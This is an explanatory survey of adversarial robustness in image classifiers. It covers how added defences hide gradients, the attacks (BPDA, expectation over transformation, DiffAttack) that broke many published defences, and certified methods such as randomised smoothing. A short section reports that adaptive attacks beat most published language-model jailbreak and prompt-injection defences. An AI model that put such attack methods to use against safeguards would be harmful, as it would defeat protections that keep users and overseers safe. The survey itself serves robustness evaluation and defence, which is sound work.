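MeanSparse seemed to add robustness until attackers took account of how it worked. The same has happened with many other components. A designer adds a filter, a detector or a source of randomness to a classifier, the standard attacks fail, and another team later removes most or all of the gain in robustness. Researchers have run enough of these tests to show which additions leave the vulnerability in place and what drawbacks they have in the meantime.

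### How a component hides the gradient

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If a component alters the image before it reaches the classifier, this gradient includes the component's derivative as a factor. When that derivative is zero, random or very large, PGD fails even if adversarial examples still exist.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways an added component can deprive an attacker of a useful gradient. The gradient shatters if the component rounds, sorts or is otherwise discontinuous, or if its arithmetic is numerically unstable. It becomes unreliable if the component is random, because the direction from one run may be useless in the next. It vanishes or explodes if the component runs a network many times in a row. If each of 1,000 runs shrinks the gradient by 10%, about 10⁻⁴⁶ of it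 remains, which rounds to zero in single precision.

Such a component may do little to protect the earlier linear classifier, which has 3,072 weights of size 0.01. If an engineer rounds every pixel value to one of 16 evenly spaced levels, about 0.067 apart, the component's derivative is zero almost everywhere, which blocks PGD. But if the values are evenly spread, an attacker who shifts each one by 8/255, or 0.031, still pushes about 47% of them over a rounding threshold, and each of those moves by 0.067. The average change is still 0.031, so the score still moves by about 0.96 and rounding gives no protection here, unlike on MNIST.

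Designers often hide gradients by accident, and a pipeline with more stages has more places where this can happen. Tramèr and colleagues examined an ensemble whose members each answer a different yes-or-no question about the image, and their combined answers work like an error-correcting code. The program scaled each member's score to between 0 and 1 and then took logarithms twice before computing the loss. These steps are mathematically harmless but numerically unstable. Removing them and using a better loss function reduced robust accuracy from a reported 57% to below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class reduced it to below 5%.

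### Restoring a usable gradient

An attacker can often repair a shattered gradient in the same way as with MeanSparse, by using a smooth approximation of the component in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Many purifiers return an image close to the one they received, so the simplest approximation is to pretend that the component does nothing. For a classifier f behind a component g, this means using

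∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

In the rounding example, this recovers the sign of every weight in one step. The attack generally takes more steps than usual because each step is slightly wrong.

Attackers can overcome a defence's randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single run gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time, and averaging 400 runs gives it 98% of the time. This kind of randomness multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of runs but does not remove the adversarial examples.

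When a component runs a long optimisation loop, the attacker may be able to avoid differentiating through it by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- Single-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed.
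- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.

Many designers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that their gradients were sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs do not cover every case, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete.

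### The re-evaluations of 2017 to 2020

Detectors were among the first defences to fail. Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks at the time. In the same year, He and colleagues studied combinations of defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*. According to Athalye and colleagues, they found that an ensemble of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

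Athalye and colleagues then tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones, fell from a claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Another defence randomly resized each image and padded its edges. An attack that averages over many random choices, which the defence's designers had dismissed as "computationally impossible", reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an image had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten to count as a success. The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training.

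In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues weakened thirteen newer defences with simpler attacks than the designers had tried. Hidden gradients often, but not always, explained the inflated claims. One defence was an ensemble whose members were trained to disagree about the wrong classes. Its designers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01, but they had stopped their attacks after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three restarts cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, cut it to zero.

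The detector in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019) shows how extra components can even help an attacker. It assumes that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images, so it adds noise to each input and flags those whose output scores change more than usual. Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores matched those of an unaltered image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these attacks with one source of noise but only 10% with ten, because running ten tests required looser thresholds to keep the false alarm rate constant. The version with ten sources ran the network thousands of times to classify a single image. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero, below the false alarm rate on unaltered images.

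### Additions that weaken adversarial training

Designers often combine a new component with adversarial training and claim that the two together are stronger than either alone. In several cases the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Component added to adversarial training | Reported robust accuracy | After re-testing | Adversarial training alone |
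|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |

Athalye and colleagues tested thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Tramèr and colleagues tested ME-Net and k-Winners-Take-All. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. In k-Winners-Take-All, each layer keeps its largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept. Its designers intended this to make gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues' figure of "over 40%" is for ResNet-18, the network design used for both ME-Net and the k-Winners-Take-All model.

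This probably happens because the component also weakens the attack used during training. If PGD cannot find the most damaging input changes, the network trains on milder ones and learns to resist only those. The same happens in catastrophic overfitting.

K-Winners-Take-All did increase the computation needed for an attack. The successful attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps, or two million gradient computations per image, compared with 20 for an ordinary twenty-step attack. But it removed nearly all of the adversarially trained network's robustness.

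### Defences that optimise at test time

Some defences do extra work on each input as it arrives, such as adjusting the image before classification or adjusting the network's internal values. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these on CIFAR-10, eight at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and one, closed-loop control, at 2/255. The running time is a multiple of the undefended network's.

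| Defence | Running cost | Reported robust accuracy | After re-testing | Same network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (stabilising layer) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| One-step learned purifier | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-Purifier | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Counter-perturbation | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
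| Closed-loop control | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP (score-based purifier) | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Reversal by self-supervision | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Self-supervised purifier | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control is the result that Croce and colleagues obtained when they reproduced the designers' test. The designers had claimed 50%.

Four of the nine defences made an already robust network slightly worse. The anti-adversary defence made no difference. It adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in its initial prediction. This cannot correct a wrong prediction, apart from rare numerical accidents, so any measured gain must come from disrupting the attack. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only the final label, robust accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

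Some of the inflated results came from how AutoAttack, the testing software, handles failed attacks. By default, it returns the original image. Designers often ran AutoAttack on the bare network and then fed the resulting images to the full defence. Because attacks on a robust network often fail, many of these images were unaltered. SODEF scored 60.9% in a test of this kind and 52.2% when the attack always returned its best attempt.

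ADP is the clearest exception to the pattern of no real gain. It protects an ordinary classifier that has no robustness of its own, and it kept 33.7% robust accuracy after re-testing. For each image, ADP makes ten noisy copies, cleans each in ten steps and averages the classifier's answers. Each step runs the cleaning network twice, so classifying one image takes 200 runs of that network and ten of the classifier. Adversarial training gives better robust accuracy without this extra inference compute, but it takes far more training compute.

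The defence also makes attacks require more computation. The attack on ADP took ten steps and averaged each gradient over 200 runs. If the defence slows gradient computation as much as it slows classification, that is about 35,000 times the work of a ten-step attack on the classifier alone. A tenth-of-a-second attack would then take about an hour. Athalye and colleagues reject such delays as evidence of robustness, since the adversarial examples still exist. An hour might deter someone who expects to gain little from one misclassified image, but the defender also needs 176 times the usual computation to classify every ordinary image.

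### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, offered a more powerful way to purify inputs. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds random noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove noise step by step. The added noise should mask the attacker's changes, and the model should restore a natural image. The defence needs enough noise to disrupt the attack, but too much may erase what the image showed.

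Without adversarial training, an ordinary classifier behind DiffPure had a clean accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10 and a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% at 8/255. But the purifier is very hard to differentiate. It runs hundreds of denoising steps through a network tens of layers deep, so the whole computation has thousands of layers. Storing them all for the backward pass takes too much memory, and the gradient may vanish or explode. DiffPure used the adjoint method, a numerical technique that saves memory but is only as accurate as the solver behind it.

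In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked a shortened version of the diffusion purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so its gradient fits in memory. They then used the resulting images against the full purifier. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) later computed the full purifier's gradient one segment at a time. They stored only the intermediate images and recomputed the rest when needed, so memory use stayed almost constant even with 1,000 steps.

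They also gave the attack an extra goal of pushing the partly cleaned image, at several points during cleaning, away from the equally noisy image produced when noise was being added. This drives the purifier towards a wrong reconstruction, and because the goal applies at intermediate steps, its gradient does not have to pass through the whole computation.

The table shows how much the measured robustness of DiffPure depends on the attack. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

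| Attack | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, a black-box search | 82.81% | Kang and colleagues |
| BPDA, treating the purifier as if it did nothing | 78.13% | Kang and colleagues |
| Adjoint attack by DiffPure's designers | 70.64% | Kang and colleagues |
| AutoAttack through the shortened purifier | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | Kang and colleagues |
| PGD through the shortened purifier, averaged over noise | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |

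One of the five warning signs was missing here, because the black-box attack did worse than the designers' white-box attack, as it should against a defence with sound gradients. The white-box attack still overestimated robustness by about 24 points. Randomness is a likely reason the black-box attack did worse, because it interferes with black-box searches as well. BPDA, the standard repair for a broken gradient, also failed, so it is not a reliable test of a long purifier.

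The two lowest results come from different methods but are almost identical, which is some reason to trust them. Lee and Kim used 512 test images, so the sampling error is about two points. Kang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results for this type of purifier are all multiples of 1/64, so their test set may have been much smaller.

Robust accuracy estimates were less stable in other settings. With perturbations limited to a straight-line distance of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 79.45% robust accuracy, which DiffAttack later reduced to 64.06%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffAttack lowered the robust accuracy of a purified ResNet-50 from 40.93% to 28.13%. Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, another diffusion purifier, whose robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under their attack. The robust accuracy of DISCO, which cleans images with a different kind of network, fell from 47.18% to zero.

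DiffPure therefore keeps about 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, roughly the same as the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. The undefended classifier would score close to zero, so diffusion purification does seem to reduce the vulnerability, unless a better attack shows otherwise. It also makes inference slow. ADP runs its cleaning network 200 times per image and takes 176 times as long as the classifier alone, and DiffPure, which uses hundreds of denoising steps, is probably about as slow. The record adversarially trained model keeps 73.71% accuracy with a network only about ten times the size of the one DiffPure protected in these tests.

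### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A later defence seemed to avoid both costs. "Ensemble everything everywhere", which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed, needs neither adversarial training nor repeated runs of the network. It works in three stages:

1. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise to them and feeds them all to the network together.
2. It attaches a small classifier to each of several intermediate layers, so that every such layer produces its own scores.
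3. It combines the scores with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers, and finally takes the third-highest value for each class.

An attacker who fools only one or two layers should therefore have little influence on the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They also had a kind of evidence that earlier defences had usually lacked. When they optimised a blank image so that the network would classify it as a cat, cat-like features appeared. Researchers had previously seen this in adversarially trained networks but not in ordinary ones.

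Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and measured 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The designers' 72% came from larger models and longer training that they had not released. To check the original attack, Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's final layer with one that guaranteed every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of images, so they improved it in stages.

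| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, with CrossMax replaced by an average while searching | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
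| Best result from this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. CrossMax sorts the layers' scores, so its output depends on only a few of them at a time and can switch abruptly from one to another. A plain average gives a much smoother gradient. The attackers searched for images that fooled the averaged version, and these images also fooled the real defence, which they would not have done if CrossMax had been the source of real robustness.

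The final attack used up to 400 steps with up to 100 random draws each, for a maximum of 40,000 gradient computations per image. This is 2,000 times as many as an ordinary twenty-step attack uses, but anyone with a GPU can still run it. The tests covered only 100 images, so the sampling error is about three points. The remaining 11% accuracy may be slightly better than that of an undefended network, but it is far below the 44% of the adversarially trained network from 2017.

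The first version of this evaluation had a serious error. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's changes from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. After k attacks, a pixel value could have moved by up to k × 8/255, and the resulting changes were ten times the defence's stated limit. Fort, one of the defence's designers, discovered the mistake. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and tested them against the original defence with a separate program. They also added results from a second team that had evaluated the defence independently. The claim of robustness still failed, but the error shows why evaluators should publish their adversarial examples, so that anyone can check whether the changes stay within the limit.

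The cat-like images turned out to be weak evidence of robustness, because non-robust networks can produce them too. ME-Net had produced the same misleading sign several years earlier.

### Randomness and persistent attackers

A random defence can give different results for the same input, so an attacker can keep resubmitting that input until the defence fails. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this weakness the nag factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, the chance that it does so N times in a row is pᴺ. An image that it gets right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of being labelled correctly 100 times in a row. A classifier with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker.

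Tramèr and colleagues found a defence so unstable that an attacker could get an error by submitting the same unaltered image repeatedly. The defence combined three networks with random sampling and misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, 45 submissions of the same image give a 90% chance of at least one error. The defender can lower that chance by drawing more samples for each answer, which takes more inference compute.

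The nag factor matters only when retrying is easy and one success is enough. A spammer can usually resend a message, while someone trying to fool a camera at a border crossing may have only one chance. Randomness also makes some black-box attacks harder, and certain mathematical guarantees depend on it, but Lucas and colleagues argue that it adds little protection against white-box attacks. They took three randomised defences, made a version of each with fixed noise, and attacked both the original and the fixed version. A defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image was equally robust in both versions once each vote used about five copies. The two versions of a purifier built on an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, gave nearly identical results.

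DiffPure fits their argument less well. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise, but 83% when the purifier alternated between two noise patterns. With three patterns, it matched the fresh-noise result. An attacker could easily average the gradient over three patterns, so much of the 21-point difference probably arose because the attack did not average. Lee and Kim used an attack that did average and got a much lower result for DiffPure, which supports this explanation.

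Fixed noise also allows a more direct test for hidden adversarial examples. Lucas and colleagues checked points on a regular grid in slices of one to six dimensions around each image, and compared the results with those of PGD in the same slices. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD found 92% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On a network with k-Winners-Take-All, PGD found 63% and the grid 95%. The defence clearly made adversarial examples harder to find by gradient. These percentages do not show whether it also made them rarer, but Tramèr and colleagues' attack, which left the defence with almost no robust accuracy, suggests that it did not.

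### Language-model defences

The record for language models is similar. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the designers had reported success rates near zero for most of the twelve. These results are not directly comparable with those for images, where attackers can make only small perturbations. They also concern research defences rather than the safeguards that companies run on their own products.

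### Selection and partial breaks

Evaluators tend to pick defences with impressive claims, which are more likely than modest ones to be overestimates. Failed attempts to break a defence are also harder to publish than successful ones. Both effects would make defences look worse than they are. On the other hand, evaluators need working code and a precise claim to test, so they may not test the least carefully documented defences.

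Athalye and colleagues' study is less open to this objection because it covered every accepted paper of a certain kind at one conference. Seven of nine is therefore a fair estimate of how often such claims failed in 2018, though nine is a small number. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen papers from three leading conferences, each meant to illustrate a different idea. They made the selection before they knew the results, and they reported every result. They sent their findings to the designers before publication. The designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

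Many of these attacks lowered robust accuracy without bringing it to zero. How much of the remaining accuracy comes from the added component depends on how the same network performs without it. The robust accuracy of one defence, which mixes each input with randomly chosen images before classification, fell from roughly 57% to 43.9%. The same adversarially trained network reaches 42.5% without the mixing, so the mixing may have added about a point or nothing. ADP's 33.7% is lower but a larger improvement, because its underlying classifier has no robustness of its own.

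The remaining robustness can also come from training rather than from the added component. An ordinarily trained version of ME-Net kept 15% accuracy under attack. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the part that deletes and reconstructs pixels and attacked the classifier alone, they could not push its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the classifier's features somewhat more robust, so a defender could drop the component and keep most of the benefit.

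Sometimes a component makes attacks slightly harder. One detector for speech recognition transcribes part of a recording and checks whether the result matches the same part of the full transcript. It raised the median change an attacker needed from 41 to 46 units, on a scale of about 65,000.

After a partial break, a stronger attack might still reduce accuracy further. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected a system of adversarially trained detectors to withstand their attacks, but they reduced its robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, with 5% of honest inputs wrongly rejected. They thought a much lower figure unlikely because the system was simple, its gradients looked sound, and doubling the number of attack steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. These are reasonable grounds for confidence, but they apply to few of the more complicated defences. When a defence has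 many interacting parts, an attack that stops making progress may have reached the limit of the vulnerability or merely run into another hidden gradient.

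## Defences with mathematical guarantees

A certificate avoids the uncertainty of testing by attack because its proof covers every allowed change to an input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the stated budget. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

A certificate guarantees that small changes to an image will not change the classifier's prediction, but that prediction may be wrong. If a classifier labels an unaltered image of a cat as a dog, a certificate for that image guarantees that the classifier will still label it as a dog after small changes.

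### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a certifiable one by adding random noise to the image many times and taking the most common answer. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is highest

Earlier guarantees for this method understated its robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee that the probabilities of the classes alone can support. If the top class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B, no change with a straight-line length below R can alter the answer, where

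R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

As in the sphere theorem, Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into standard deviations.

Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the base classifier f labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and no more than 10% as any other class. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If f labelled 99% of the copies "cat" and no more than 1% as any other class, the radius would be 1.16.

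The proof starts from the fact that an attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. On an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.5 typically shifts the image by a distance of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius. The old and new clouds therefore overlap heavily, and the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with every "cat" answer on the near side. After a move of length δ, the share of "cat" votes is still at least

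Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. In the example, a move of 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least 75% of the votes, and only at 0.64 can its share fall to 50%.

The guarantee does not depend on the size of the base classifier f, how its designers trained it, or whether an attacker can compute a useful gradient. f may have adversarial examples close to every image, provided they are too rare among the noisy copies to change the vote. Within the certified radius, smoothing therefore removes the vulnerability of the combined system, even though f alone remains vulnerable.

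The lack of a certificate does not prove that a classifier is vulnerable. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier that no perturbation of any size can fool, but whose certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. The formula for the radius uses only the vote shares at one point, so the radius must hold for the worst classifier that could have produced them.

### A hundred thousand runs per certificate

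Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the defender estimates them by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 50%, set p_B to 1 − p_A and report the class and the radius, which simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

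Certifying a prediction for one ImageNet photograph, with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier, took 110 seconds on one GPU. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies of the image, but the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Because of this limit, the certified accuracies below drop suddenly to zero. Cohen and colleagues measured them on 500 ImageNet photographs.

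| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

Papers usually report the best certified accuracy for each radius, but no single system achieves them all. To get any guarantee at radius 2, a defender must accept 44% clean accuracy and can certify only 38% of images at radius 0.5.

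The guarantee applies to the ideal vote g, but a deployed system estimates that vote from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues set the sampling so that each prediction has at most a 0.1% chance of differing from g. If the error rate were at that limit, an attacker who submitted the same image 700 times would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. This is a milder form of the nag factor of Lucas and colleagues. An attacker can also make the system abstain by moving the image almost to the edge of the certified radius, where two classes get nearly equal votes.

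### Adding a diffusion denoiser

Smoothing needs a base classifier that recognises very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs, which lowered its accuracy. Denoised smoothing instead cleans each noisy copy with a separate network and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters as the denoiser and a classifier with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy, both without further training. They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

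| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At the lowest noise level, the system classified 828 of the 1,000 unaltered photographs correctly and certified 711 of them at radius 0.5. No attack within that distance can succeed on those 711, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The other 117 may or may not be vulnerable. The defence lowers clean accuracy by about six percentage points at this noise level and nearly 29 at the highest, compared with the classifier on its own.

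The previous best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 57%. At radius 3, however, Carlini and colleagues' diffusion-based method reached 13.1%, while the best earlier methods exceeded 20%. They suspect that when the noise is this strong, the diffusion model fills in details from another class.

This system cleans each copy of an image in one step, whereas DiffPure takes hundreds. Using one step saves computation and also gave more accurate results, because every extra random step can replace real detail with invented detail. A sampler without this randomness did better than a single step on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy on the cleaned images from 50.8% to 54.0% at σ = 1.0 with the stronger of two classifiers, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

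The system certified 63.8% of test images at radius 0.5, with both networks trained only on CIFAR-10 apart from some fine-tuning of the classifier on denoised images. DiffAttack measured 64.06% robust accuracy for DiffPure at the same radius. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but certified accuracy need not be much lower than the accuracy an unproven purifier keeps under the best attack so far.

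The proof requires far more computation. On CIFAR-10, the system processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 GPU, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies took about two minutes. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies and reported a processing time of 1.5 seconds per image, in batches of 32. A certificate would take about four hours if that figure is per image, as stated, or about eight minutes if it is for a whole batch.

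Research in 2025 kept this basic design. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces part of the lost accuracy to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. It trains the classifier to tolerate those errors and claims the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for perturbations measured by straight-line distance. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) claims better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation that diffusion methods need. In a test on 250 ImageNet photographs, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that the extra computation of taking five votes instead of one in the denoising stage raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

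### Deterministic certificates

Some certificates involve no sampling and have no chance of error. Bound propagation, for example, works through the network layer by layer, computing an upper and a lower limit on each unit's output over all allowed inputs. Its simplest form takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. But because it computes each unit's limits separately, it doesn't account for how units depend on one another. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the separate limits allow anything from −2 to 2. Such errors build up over many layers until the limits are too wide to prove robustness.

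In 2019, Cohen and colleagues noted that no method of this kind had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Exact verification is NP-hard and had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Training a network to be easy to verify also restricts what it can learn. On CIFAR-10, smoothing outperformed a related method at all but the smallest radii, even when both used the same small network design. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the other method's training, which had driven many weights to zero.

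A second approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant and divides the winning score's margin by that constant to get a certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, emphasise that such a certificate takes only one forward pass. But multiplying the constants of the individual layers usually gives a very loose upper bound. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, although the network's true constant may be far smaller. Semidefinite programming, an optimisation method, can give tighter bounds, but ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, point out that it scales poorly when applied to the whole network at once.

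Designers can avoid the problem by building networks out of orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product of these constants is also 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training with little computation, and increased the size of such networks to two billion parameters. Most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million.

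The table compares the methods on ImageNet at radius 1.

| Method | Network runs per certificate | Chance of a wrong certificate | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | 100,100 | Up to 0.1% | 57% | 37% |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | about 10,000 | Small | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 1 | None | 41.0% | 22.4% |

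LipNeXt needs thousands of times less computation per certificate than denoised smoothing, but it certifies fewer than half as many images and its clean accuracy is 36 points lower. Denoised smoothing benefits from components trained on extra data, but the smoothed ResNet-50 of 2019 used no such data and still beats LipNeXt on both measures. A developer who needs a certificate for every input in real time may still prefer LipNeXt, because smoothing takes minutes per input.

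Deterministic certificates improve slowly as networks grow. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, increasing the network from 64 million to one billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised it from 21.1% to 22.4%, compared with a previous best of 14.2%. LipNeXt's lead is smaller at radius 36/255 (about 0.14), where it certified 41.2% of images. BRONet, an older design with 86 million parameters, certified 40.7% when trained with extra generated images, which suggests that more data can help almost as much as making the network 23 times larger.

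The CIFAR-10 results also show that larger networks need more training data. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images, the larger network's certified accuracy was 54.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in certified accuracy to overfitting on a small dataset, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robust learning requires more examples.

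### What the guarantees leave out

The certified radii are small. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can change one pixel by the full range of 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph can move each value by only about two-thirds of a step.

Changes that are small in every pixel can therefore be far outside the radius. The usual ImageNet budget lets an attacker change every value by 4/255, a straight-line distance of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1. No system in the tables has a certified radius above 4. In general, a certificate of radius R guarantees protection against per-value changes of only R/√d, where d is the number of values. Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian smoothing cannot guarantee more from the vote shares alone, because the region it protects is exactly a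 ball.

This weakness grows with the number of values if the noise level stays the same. However, higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels partly repeat one another. Cohen and colleagues showed that doubling an image's width and height can double the certified radius. Since √d also doubles, the protection per value then stays the same, so higher resolution alone need not make the weakness worse.

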